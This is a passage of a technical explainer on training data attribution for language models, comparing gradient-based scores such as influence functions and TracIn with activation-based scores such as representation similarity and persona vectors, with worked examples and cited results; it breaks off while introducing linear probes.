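# Gradient-based and activation-based measures of training-data influence, and why they identify different examples

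## What it means for a training example to influence an output

Training data attribution scores a model's training examples by how much each one contributed to something the model does. This behaviour, called the query, may be a single answer, a misclassified photograph or a general tendency such as flattery. A large language model learns from billions of documents, far more than its developers could read, and attribution is meant to give them a short list of the ones that matter for the query.

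One use of attribution is debugging. An engineer whose classifier keeps confusing two categories can look up the training examples behind the mistakes and may find wrong labels among them. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) points out that people adversely affected by an automated decision might also contest it if the examples behind it are of poor quality. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods on language models, covers choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples and tracing factual statements to their sources. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) adds crediting and paying the data's rights holders.

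*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into two families. Gradient-based scores estimate how the model would differ if an example had counted for more or less in training. Representation-based scores measure how close examples are in some feature space. They are activation-based when the features are the model's own internal states.

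### Parameters, losses and activations

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The loss measures how badly the model's output on one example misses the target. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that came next. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

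Activations are the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes between input and output. After training, the parameters are fixed, but the activations change with each input and are the model's internal description of it. Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training that starts from an existing model and uses a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as questions with good answers.

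Suppose a toy model predicts the price of a home by multiplying its floor area by a fixed price per square metre. That price is the model's only parameter, and training chooses the value that minimises the sum of squared errors on past sales. The training data contain two flats of 50 square metres that sold for 200,000 euros each and a mansion of 500 square metres that sold for 1,000,000 euros. The best fit is about 2,039 euros per square metre. The model therefore predicts a price of 101,961 euros for the query, a third flat of 50 square metres, which is about half of what the other two sold for.

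### Two questions

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) frames the influence of a training example as a counterfactual question about how a model's prediction would change if that example were different or absent. The size of that change is the example's counterfactual effect. One can also ask the representational question of which training examples the model encodes in much the same way as the query. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) treats such examples as a form of explanation, since they show a user which known cases the model's prediction resembles.

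People who want to know which training examples influenced an output often look for examples with similar representations instead, because this takes less computation. Sun and colleagues state the underlying assumption that training examples whose representations lie close to that of a test input probably influenced the prediction. This is reasonable because a network processes inputs it encodes alike in much the same way, so a training step on one tends to change the output on the other. But the method can miss influential examples and select ones that had little influence.

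A training example can closely match an output without having taught the model anything new. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds passages of a language model's answer word for word in its training data. When the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the system returned ten matching snippets. If any one of those pages were deleted, the other nine would still contain the fact. Liu and colleagues use the heuristic that overlapping texts are likely to be influential, but they warn users against treating any match as a cause of the output.

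The same thing happens in very simple classifiers. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives an example with several clusters of points in which removing any one point from a larger cluster does not move the decision boundary, and only removing the one isolated point has an effect. In an example from *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026), once every training point has been duplicated, removing any single point has no effect. This is an old puzzle about causes. Removing one copy changes nothing while the others remain, though together the copies may be the whole reason for the output.

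The estate agent's mansion is the opposite case, a dissimilar example that changed the output a great deal. No example in the data is less like a small flat, but the mansion shares a parameter with the flats and, because of its size, almost determines its value. Removing the mansion raises the query's predicted price to 200,000 euros, while removing one of the flats, which have exactly the same floor area as the query, changes the prediction by less than 1,000 euros.

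Language models offer less artificial cases. Sindlinger and colleagues recount an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed from a training corpus all phrases of the type "a beautiful five days". The models still came to handle the construction, thanks to related constructions elsewhere in the text. Sentences without the phrase had taught it, and a search for close matches in wording would pass over them. (A search by activations might or might not find them, depending on how the model encodes the related constructions.)

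Which question matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour by deleting data needs the counterfactual answer, while someone who wants to show a user comparable cases may need only the representational one. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, draw a related distinction between sources that contributed to an output and sources that only support what it states. The supporting sources need not be in the training data. They also mention a use that requires two tests, in which a training text might count as memorised if it matches the output exactly and was highly influential in producing it.

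### Removal, reweighting and groups

The counterfactual question is incomplete. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that an influence has a definite value only after one has fixed the behaviour to measure, the intervention on the example, and the training process that turns the intervention into a new model. Three interventions are common in the literature.

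The simplest definition of influence is leave-one-out, which compares a model trained on the full set with one trained on the same set without the example. The example's influence is the difference between the two models' responses to the query.

Infinitesimal reweighting varies an example's weight continuously instead of either including or excluding the example. In a set of N examples, each normally has weight 1/N in the average loss. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) subtract an amount ε from one example's weight, so that ε = 0 means full inclusion and ε = 1/N means exclusion. The derivative of the trained parameters with respect to ε, taken at ε = 0, is the rate at which they change as the weight begins to fall. Multiplying this derivative by 1/N estimates how removing the example would change the parameters, without any retraining.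 The influence function, the best-known gradient-based score, is based on this estimate.

Removal of a group drops several examples together. For the estate agent's model all three interventions are easy to work out by hand:

| Sales left out | Actual change in the predicted price (euros) | Forecast from infinitesimal reweighting (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| One flat | −971 | −961 |
| Both flats | −1,961 | −1,922 |
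| The mansion | +98,039 | +1,922 |

For the flats the forecast is good. For the mansion it is too small by a factor of 51. The reason is visible in an exact formula that Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give for a fit of this kind. If β is the fitted parameter and S the set of removed examples, then

$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{-S}=\frac{\sum_{s\in S}x_s r_s}{\sum_{t\notin S}x_t^2}$$

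where x is the floor area and r the error that remains after the fit (actual price minus predicted price). The numerator contains the error, so a sale whose price the model already hits exactly has no effect when it goes, even if it is the query's twin. The denominator counts only the examples that stay. Infinitesimal reweighting keeps the full denominator, 255,000, whereas after the mansion has gone only 5,000 remains.

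A single example seldom has as much influence in a large training set as it does in a set of three. But removing an example and reweighting it are different interventions, and Li and colleagues found that they produce different rankings of examples even in an image classifier that can be solved exactly, without approximation error.

The effect of a group of examples is also not simply the sum of their individual effects. Konrad and Kuschnig distinguish joint influence, where examples that have little effect alone have a large effect together, from masking, where an example looks unimportant until others are removed. Duplicates are the clearest case. For linear regression, *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) proves that removing all c copies of an example has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one, where the leverage h measures how strongly a single copy pulls the fit towards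 itself. This factor is always greater than c, and with four copies and a leverage of 0.2 it is sixteen.

Testing every possible group of training examples to find the most influential one would take too long. Konrad and Kuschnig calculate that checking every group of ten among a hundred examples would take about 200 days, even at a millionth of a second per group.

### The cost and the noise of retraining

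An example's influence is easy to define by removing the example and retraining the model, but measuring it that way is prohibitively expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training its 32-billion-parameter language model took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end GPUs, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. At that rate, leaving out 1,000 documents one at a time would cost $2.75 billion and occupy the same machines for about 150 years. The training data for the previous generation, OLMo 2, contained 3.2 billion documents.

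Retraining once without each example would not be enough to measure its influence, because the starting parameters and batch order are usually random, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Leaving out one example tends to change the response only slightly, and a new random seed can change it more. Nguyen and colleagues found that, in small image classifiers, the spread of the measured effect across runs often exceeded its average size.

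*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes the standard remedy, expected leave-one-out, which repeats the training under several seeds and averages the differences. This multiplies the number of training runs by the number of seeds. *LoRIF* (2026) reports training a small language model 2,550 times to measure the effect of removing 50 text sequences, one at a time, from a set of 1,024. Each of 50 seeds required one run on the full set and one for each removal.

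Averaging also discards information. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prefer to treat the outcome of training as a probability distribution. They give a case in which removing one training point barely changes the average prediction but makes predictions vary much more from run to run.

Someone who has a finished model but not its training procedure cannot retrain it. For this situation, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) measure the model's sensitivity to an example instead of the example's contribution to the model, in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. They train the finished model further, with and without the example, and compare the two results. This measures how the model would respond to further training on the example, which may differ from the example's effect during the original training.

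### Checking a score against retraining

Attribution scores are substitutes for retraining, so researchers check them against actual retraining when it is feasible. According to work reviewed in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), influence estimates for language models can correspond only weakly to the effects of actually deleting or reweighting training examples.

Rank correlation is the usual measure of how similarly two methods order the same examples. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation. Because it uses only the order, two methods can agree perfectly even if their scores are in different units.

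Researchers can validate a score by retraining. They compute the score for a set of examples, retrain the model with each example removed in turn, and measure how much the response to the query changes. They then take the rank correlation between the scores and the measured changes. This tests only whether the score predicts the counterfactual effect of removing an example. An activation-based score can fail this test and still correctly identify which examples the model encodes similarly to the query.

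The effect of removing a single example is noisy, so many studies instead retrain on large random subsets of the training data. They then test whether the influence score predicts which subsets give a higher or lower response to the query. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual responses, averaged over queries.

Noise weakens this measure too. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that the Pearson correlation shrinks by a factor of √(1 + λ/R). Here R is the number of runs per subset, and λ is the variance of the training noise divided by the variance of the real differences between subsets. The paper estimates λ at 3.43 for an image classifier and at 0.19 and 0.39 for two language tasks. For the image classifier, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.24 with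 one run per subset and as 0.39 with five, so a low correlation may be partly due to noise.

The prediction for a subset is normally the sum of its members' individual scores, but Sun and colleagues object that a sum cannot capture interactions between examples. A score could rank the effects of removing single examples correctly and still do poorly on subsets.

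## How gradient-based scores are computed and what they estimate

The influence function comes from 1970s robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) brought it into modern machine learning.

### Deriving the influence function

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z of a model with parameters θ. Training on N examples ideally ends at the parameters θ* where the average loss is lowest. Now give example z a small extra weight ε. The best parameters become

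$$\theta^*(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, and this stays true as ε varies:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla L(z_i,\theta^*(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*(\varepsilon))=0$$

The next step is to differentiate this equation with respect to ε at ε = 0. The sum changes only because the parameters move, and the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, says how fast. The other term contributes the gradient of z. Hence

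$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z,\theta^*)=0,\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

The parameters move against the gradient of z, as in an ordinary training step, but the inverse Hessian rescales the movement. It is large in directions where the training loss is flat and small where the loss curves steeply. By the chain rule, the loss on a query q changes at the rate −∇L(q)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z). The influence function is this rate with its sign reversed:

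$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

A positive score means that giving z more weight lowers the loss on the query. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted increase in the query's loss is I(z, q)/N. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) use the same sign in *RelatIF*. The 2017 formula has the opposite sign, as Sindlinger and colleagues point out, so it gives helpful examples negative scores.

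In the estate agent's model, the Hessian is a single number, 85,000, if the loss is half the squared error. Suppose the query flat also sold for 200,000 euros. Each flat in the training data then scores about +283 million and the mansion about −565 million, so giving the mansion more weight would worsen the prediction. The three scores sum to zero. The scores for any model at a minimum do the same, because the training gradients cancel there. The influence function therefore describes a balance between examples that pull the fit in opposite directions.

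The derivation requires the loss to be at a minimum and the Hessian H to be invertible. Predicting the effect of removing an example also requires the response to be nearly linear out to −1/N. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets the first two conditions, but large neural networks usually meet neither. They have more parameters than the data can determine, so the loss is flat in some directions and H has no inverse. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, where the curvature can be negative. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the formula is then undefined.

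To repair H, practitioners replace it with the Gauss-Newton Hessian G and add a damping constant λ to the curvature in every direction, so they invert G + λI, where I is the identity matrix. G is computed as if the network's outputs were linear in the parameters, and it has no negative curvature for the usual losses. If λ is very large, G + λI is nearly a multiple of the identity, so the score is nearly proportional to the dot product of the two gradients.

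### Approximating the Hessian

Even the repaired matrix is far too large to store, because it has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. The formula reduces the work somewhat, since one can multiply the query's gradient by the inverse matrix once and then take the dot product of the result with each training gradient. But the usual iterative solvers often need thousands of steps for that one multiplication, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

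*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) made the calculation feasible for large language models with an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC builds on K-FAC, an older approximation that treats each layer of the network separately. A layer's gradient is the product of its input activations and its error signal, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. K-FAC assumes that these two vary independently, so it can approximate the layer's curvature matrix with two smaller matrices, one for the activations and one for the error signals. The error signals in this step are computed with labels sampled from the model's own predictions. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of a million entries each replace one of a trillion. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature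 along each of them directly.

With this method, Grosse and colleagues scored training text for models of up to 52 billion parameters, up from a previous record of 300 million. They included only the parameters of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, one of the two main parts of each layer, and searched only a fraction of the training corpus. The extra step may not always be worth the computation. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear improvement from it and used K-FAC.

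### Scores without a Hessian

Replacing the Hessian H with the identity matrix reduces the computation needed. The score is then the dot product ∇L(q)·∇L(z), which is positive when a small training step on z would lower the loss on the query q.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn. In its ideal form, an example's score is the total fall in the query's loss across all the training steps that use that example. The scores of all examples therefore sum to the entire fall in the query's loss between the start and end of training, whereas influence-function scores sum to zero when the model is at a minimum of the training loss. TracIn thus measures how each example contributed to the query's loss during training, while influence functions estimate how the trained model would respond to a change in the training data.

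Recording every step would mean choosing the queries before training. For a small step of size η, however, the fall in the query's loss is approximately η times the dot product of the gradients. The practical version evaluates this product at k saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_i)$$

The ideal version assumes that each training step uses a single example. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this assumption unrealistic because training that way would be far too slow. When a step uses a batch, Pruthi and colleagues divide the credit among its examples according to the dot products. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, their estimate of a step's effect had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss.

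The choice of checkpoints matters more. On the same digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training reproduced the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients shrink once the loss levels off. In an image classifier trained with deliberately wrong labels, the 30th checkpoint identified more of the mislabelled deer and frogs and the 150th more of the trucks, probably because the network learned these classes at different times. Scores computed from only the finished model miss this information.

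TracIn's formula also assumes plain gradient descent, and Pruthi and colleagues say it should change for other training algorithms. Most language models train with Adam, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A parameter with small but steady gradients can therefore move as far as one with large gradients. LESS, a method Xia and colleagues published in 2024 for choosing fine-tuning data, accounts for this by replacing the training example's gradient with the update Adam would make for that example. It leaves the query's gradient unchanged. It then computes the cosine similarity between the two at each checkpoint and sums the results, weighting each by that checkpoint's step size.

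Storage is a problem for all these scores. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, report that a single gradient of a model with 1.2 billion parameters takes up about 4.7 gigabytes, so the gradients for a thousand examples would take up about 4.7 terabytes. LESS and many other methods therefore multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which yields a much shorter vector and roughly preserves dot products. Other methods keep the gradient of only some parts of the network.

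Hinterleitner and colleagues tested how much accuracy such shortcuts lose. Given a paraphrase of a training example, they used the cosine similarity between gradients to pick out the original from five similar candidates. The full gradient identified it 99.3% of the time, as did the gradient of the embedding layer alone. When the model itself had written the answer to the paraphrased prompt, the full gradient succeeded only 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing, while one type of MLP matrix averaged 25.6%. Compression therefore doesn't explain the poor result in the second test. The result may not be an error either, because the model's own answer may depend little on the one training example with a similar prompt.

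### What the Hessian adds

The dot product treats each example as if it were alone in the training data. A small linear model with ten training examples illustrates what this leaves out. Each example has one active feature, and the prediction is the weight of that feature. Nine examples are identical and have feature A, while the tenth has feature B. Suppose the target exceeds the prediction by 1 for every example, and the loss is half the squared error.

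The two features never occur together, so the Hessian's off-diagonal entries are zero. The curvature is 9/10 along A and 1/10 along B. The query has feature A at strength 2 and B at strength 1, and its target also exceeds the prediction by 1.

| Training example | Dot product | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine copies | 2 | 2.2 |
| The single example with feature B | 1 | 10 |

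The dot product ranks all nine copies above the single example, while the influence function ranks them all below it. With k copies among N examples, the curvature along A is k/N, so each copy has an influence of 2N/k and the group's total is 2N regardless of k. The dot product gives each copy a score of 2, however many copies there are.

The calculation holds the error fixed to isolate the effect of curvature. In actual training, the model would fit an example better the more often it occurred, so the error and both scores would also shrink. Real corpora contain near copies more often than exact ones, and the same discount applies to near copies to the extent that their gradients point in the same direction.

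Researchers disagree about whether the discount is desirable. Pruthi and colleagues consider it a weakness of the leave-one-out question that removing one of several duplicates changes nothing. This is a fair complaint when the goal is to find where a behaviour came from, because the text the model learned it from may be missing from the top of the list precisely because it was so common. The low score is correct, however, for deciding whether to delete one document. The influence function can also help trace a behaviour to its source if the scores of the copies are added together. In the example they total 20, twice the score of the single example. But this requires knowing which examples belong together.

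### What the scores estimate in a real network

If a network is not at a minimum, it is unclear what the repaired formula estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced its disagreement with retraining to five sources. Two are ordinary errors of approximation, which arise from drawing a straight line through a curved response and from solving the matrix equation inexactly. The other three are differences in the question:

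- Retraining goes back to the initial parameters, whereas the influence function describes small movements around the finished ones.
- Damping holds the parameters close to their present values.
- A network that stopped early would go on improving if training continued, with or without the example, so part of what retraining measures is the effect of training for longer.

In experiments on networks ranging from small classifiers to a two-layer language model, these three differences accounted for most of the disagreement. For logistic regression, all five sources of disagreement were small.

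Bae and colleagues then wrote down a question that the formula does answer, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θˢ denotes the finished parameters, the PBRF is

$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\varepsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here D_i, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the network's output on training example i has moved from the output of the finished model. The PBRF describes how the model would change if one raised its loss on z while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. At ε = 0, the finished model is the exact optimum of this objective, no matter how early training stopped. The derivation of the influence function therefore holds, with G + λI in place of H.

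To test this, they deleted 20 random training examples one at a time and compared the predicted change in test loss with three measured changes. The table shows the rank correlations for networks that classify handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from the initial parameters | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
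| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only twenty noisy effects per network, the individual figures are imprecise, but the gap between the last column and the others is too wide to be due to chance. The gap shows that the approximations in the formula are mostly sound, though not that the PBRF is what a user wants to know. Wei and colleagues object that its unusual objective was tailored to be close to influence functions. Grosse and colleagues, who checked EK-FAC against the PBRF, leave open how well the PBRF captures what happens in training, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations of a network's internal representations. Researchers still use it as a reference, for example in *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the influence of groups.

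Wei and colleagues propose further training of the finished model as the standard, keeping the ordinary training loss. They show that the dot product and the influence function both approximate the effect of leaving an example out of this further training, without assuming that the model is at a minimum. A straight-line approximation of the loss around the finished parameters gives a predicted effect proportional to the dot product. Including the curvature gives the influence function plus a term for the distance the model would move anyway, which existing methods drop.

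Wei and colleagues' experiments, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, covered four tabular datasets, an image classifier and a text classifier. They left out 50 or 100 examples one at a time, averaged each result over 100 random seeds, and compared the measured effects with the scores by cosine similarity. The dot product was among the best methods at first, but its agreement with further training declined as that training went on. Influence functions computed with iterative solvers held steady or improved, but never reached the dot product's peak. EK-FAC did at least as well as LiSSA, one of those solvers, on three datasets and worse on the other three.

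The dot product describes a single small step, so it makes sense that it becomes less accurate as the steps accumulate. The curvature correction did not produce a better match at any point, which is more surprising because earlier work had generally found Hessian-based methods stronger. Part of the explanation may be that much of the earlier work could use checkpoints or retrained models, and used different tests.

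Agreement was much lower for images and text than for tables. In the text classifier, all but one or two of the measured effects for each test sentence were close to zero, and none of the scores reproduced this pattern well. Wei and colleagues also compared the scores with retraining from scratch on two of the tabular datasets and found almost no correlation. So for a neural network, a gradient-based score computed from the finished model alone is better evidence of how that model would respond to a little more training than of what would have happened without the example.

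### Large gradients and normalised scores

The dot product of two gradients depends on their lengths as well as the angle between them. Examples that the model fits badly tend to have long gradients, so mislabelled examples and outliers can score highly for many unrelated queries. The inverse Hessian does not prevent this.

Barshan and colleagues measured the effect on a small image classifier. They used an influence function to list the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. The resulting 50,000 entries contained only 4,869 different images, and the model gave the correct labels of these images an average probability of 0.51. Another of their models predicted the language of origin of surnames. For the Russian name Vasyukov, the six highest-scoring training examples were all Russian names that the model misclassified as Japanese, such as Nasikan and Jugai.

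The simplest remedy is to divide by the lengths of the gradients, which turns the dot product into a cosine. RelatIF, the method of Barshan and colleagues, divides the influence function by the size of the change that the training example causes in the model as a whole. It has two versions:

$$\frac{I(z,q)}{\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z)\rVert}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{I(z,q)}{\sqrt{I(z,z)}}$$

The first measures the overall change by how far the parameters move, and the second by how much the model's predictions shift. Both identify the example that affects the query most for a given overall change. With the first version, the 50,000 places went to 26,381 different images, with an average probability of 0.91. The examples for Vasyukov became Gasyukov, Tsayukov and other names ending in "kov".

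Normalising discards the size of the effect. If two examples have gradients in the same direction but one gradient is a hundred times longer, their cosines with the query are equal, although the predicted effects of removing them differ by a factor of a hundred. In practice, discarding this information can make little difference. Barshan and colleagues retrained a digit classifier without the top example for each of 100 test images. The loss on the test image changed by 0.0106 on average when the example was selected using the influence function and by 0.0084 when it was selected using the first version of RelatIF, a difference within the margin of error. Removing the test image's nearest neighbour changed the loss by 0.0048. The parameters moved about ten times as far with the influence function's selections as with RelatIF's. Wei and colleagues, however, found that the dot product generally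 tracked further training better than the cosine did, and their derivation gives no reason to normalise.

Gradient length is useful for finding faulty data. Pruthi and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of the training images in a standard dataset, then ranked all the images by each one's influence on itself, which in TracIn is a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions. Both methods used only the last layer of the network. Cosine similarity can't rank images this way because the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1.

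For text, gradient length also depends on the length of the passage. A language model's loss is usually an average over tokens, the words and word fragments it reads, and in a long passage the gradients of different tokens partly cancel. Short passages therefore tend to have longer gradients, which is one reason LESS uses the cosine. But normalising can favour short passages too. Sindlinger and colleagues normalised their scores to keep outliers from dominating, and examined the ten highest-scoring sentences for each factual query in models trained on Wikipedia. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these mentioned a correct entity. They attribute the fragments' high scores to the normalisation, which gives a single mention of a name more weight when the sequence contains little else.

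## How activation-based scores are computed and what they assume

To compute an activation-based score, the user runs the model on a training example and on the query, records some of the activations, and measures how similar they are. This takes one forward pass per text and no gradients. Each text yields a vector of a few thousand numbers, whereas a full gradient has one number for every parameter.

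Computing an activation-based score requires five choices: which model checkpoint to run, which layer to record, which tokens to include, how to combine their activations into one vector, and how to compare two vectors. Published scores differ in all five, and each choice can change the ranking of training examples.

### From a text to one vector

Most language models today are transformers, which hold one vector of activations for each token and update it layer by layer. A text of n tokens has n vectors at any one layer. Because texts differ in length, the first step in computing a score is to reduce each text's vectors to a single vector, which is called pooling.

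RepSim, short for representation similarity, keeps only the last token's vector at the final layer:

$$\mathrm{RepSim}(z,q)=\mathrm{sim}\big(h_T^{(L)}(z),\,h_T^{(L)}(q)\big)$$

Here L is the final layer, T is the last token of each text, and sim is usually the cosine or the dot product. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) chose this position in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* because it gathers the information the model uses to predict the next word. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. But the final layer feeds directly into the prediction of the next word, so at the end of a finished answer, the vector may reflect how answers end more than what this one contained.

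Mean pooling averages the vectors of all tokens instead:

$$\bar h^{(\ell)}(z)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}h_t^{(\ell)}(z)$$

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares twelve attribution methods, including both versions. It also tests replacing the activations with a vector that describes the model's attention patterns, meaning how strongly each token draws on the others.

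Averaging suits properties that run through a whole text. *SYNC* (2026), a paper on controlling a model's persona, averages over the response on the grounds that no single token carries a persona. Averaging is less suited to local properties. One wrong word in a 200-token answer contributes half a percent of the average directly, though it may also alter the vectors of later tokens.

The choice of tokens also determines whether a score depends on the training answer. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes three versions of its vectors: an average over the prompt, an average over the response, and the last token of the prompt. The first and third do not depend on the response. If two training examples have the same prompt but opposite answers, a prompt-based score is the same for both, although they would push the model in opposite directions.

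*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests pooling in RepT, a hybrid method that joins the activation of the last prompt token to a gradient taken at the first response token. Pooling over all tokens instead made the method worse at finding harmful training examples. This may not carry over to plain RepSim, because the pooling also affected the gradient half of the vector.

### Layer and checkpoint

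Roughly, early layers encode the words, middle layers encode more abstract properties, and the last layers prepare the prediction of the next word. RepSim uses the final layer by convention. For RepT, Li and colleagues look for the point where the activations change most from one layer to the next, and use the final layer if none stands out. In their tests, the choice of layer made little difference for finding harmful examples, and only the early layers did slightly worse. For tracing false facts, the layers where the activations changed most did better. A plausible reason is that a harmful request differs from a harmless one in its vocabulary, while a false statement about silver looks much like a true one.

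The checkpoint can come from before or after fine-tuning, and some scores use both. Li and colleagues (2024) tracked RepSim through fine-tuning and found that it matched test examples to training examples of the same kind well throughout, while the gradient-based scores were unstable. However, a score that changes little during training may mostly reflect distinctions the model could already make beforehand, and so provide little information about what the training added.

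### Comparing two vectors

As with gradients, increasing a vector's length scales up the dot product but leaves the cosine unchanged. Any difference in length adds to the Euclidean distance. The activations of most texts also share a large common component, which carries no information about any particular text. Subtracting the average vector (mean-centring) removes this component. Schoenegger and Roth do this before they look up an example's nearest neighbours.

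Suppose the query's activation is (10, 1) and the activations of three training examples, A, B and C, are (9, 4), (13, −3) and (8, −1). The three examples average (10, 0), so the first number is mostly shared and the second distinguishes the texts.

| Training example | Dot product | Cosine | Distance | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (9, 4) | 94 | 0.950 | 3.16 | 0.97 |
| B (13, −3) | 127 | 0.947 | 5.00 | −0.71 |
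| C (8, −1) | 79 | 0.975 | 2.83 | −0.45 |

The dot product ranks B first because B's vector is the longest. The cosine and the distance both rank C first. A comes first only after centring, because it is the only example on the same side of the average as the query. The uncentred cosines are so close that a little noise could reorder them. Two studies that report "activation similarity" may therefore have ranked the same data quite differently.

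### Scores for a concept instead of a single query

A query is one particular output, and much of its content may be unrelated to the behaviour being studied. Someone who wants to know why a model flatters its users has to pick a flattering answer, and if that answer is about a business plan, the nearest training examples may also be about business plans. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to attribution from single queries in general, including attribution by gradients. The alternative is to replace the query with a concept vector, a direction in activation space that represents the behaviour.

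Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a standard way to build one in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure, which they adapted to models without fine-tuning:

1. Write two contrasting instructions for the trait, for example one that asks the model to be evil and one that asks it to be harmless.
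2. Have the model answer the same questions under each instruction. One of their questions is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and the evil answer is to keep the money and return the wallet. They used 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction, which made 100 answers per persona.
3. Have a second model grade every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard the answers that fail.
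4. Average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer, at one layer, and then average over the answers in each group.
5. Subtract the second group's average from the first:

$$v=\bar a_{+}-\bar a_{-}$$

The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever the two groups share, such as the topics of the questions, and leave the trait. This works only as well as the groups match. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps a question only if both of its answers pass the filter, so the topics stay balanced. If the filter instead drops answers from each group separately, the groups may cover different questions, and part of that difference will remain in v. Even with perfect pairing, v will partly encode properties that go along with the trait, such as length if evil answers tend to be longer than harmless ones.

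Researchers can test a concept vector by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. If the trait becomes stronger, the model uses that direction to produce the behaviour. Steering also helps researchers choose the layer, and the layers that work best tend to be past the middle. Kowal and colleagues follow Chen and colleagues in using layer 20 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B. But a successful steering test does not show that training examples with a large component along v taught the model the trait.

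Concept vectors also change during training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted usable vectors from OLMo 3 after only 0.22% of its pretraining, and these still steered the finished model. But the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. It is therefore safer to take the vector and the activations it is compared with from the same checkpoint.

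A linear probe is another source of concept vectors. Rosser and Lee had a language model write answers that would score very high or very low for a behaviour, and trained a logistic regression to tell their activations apart. The regression's weights w give the direction, and the score of document x is

$$s(x)=\hat w^\top\big(h(x)-\mu\big),\qquad \hat w=\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

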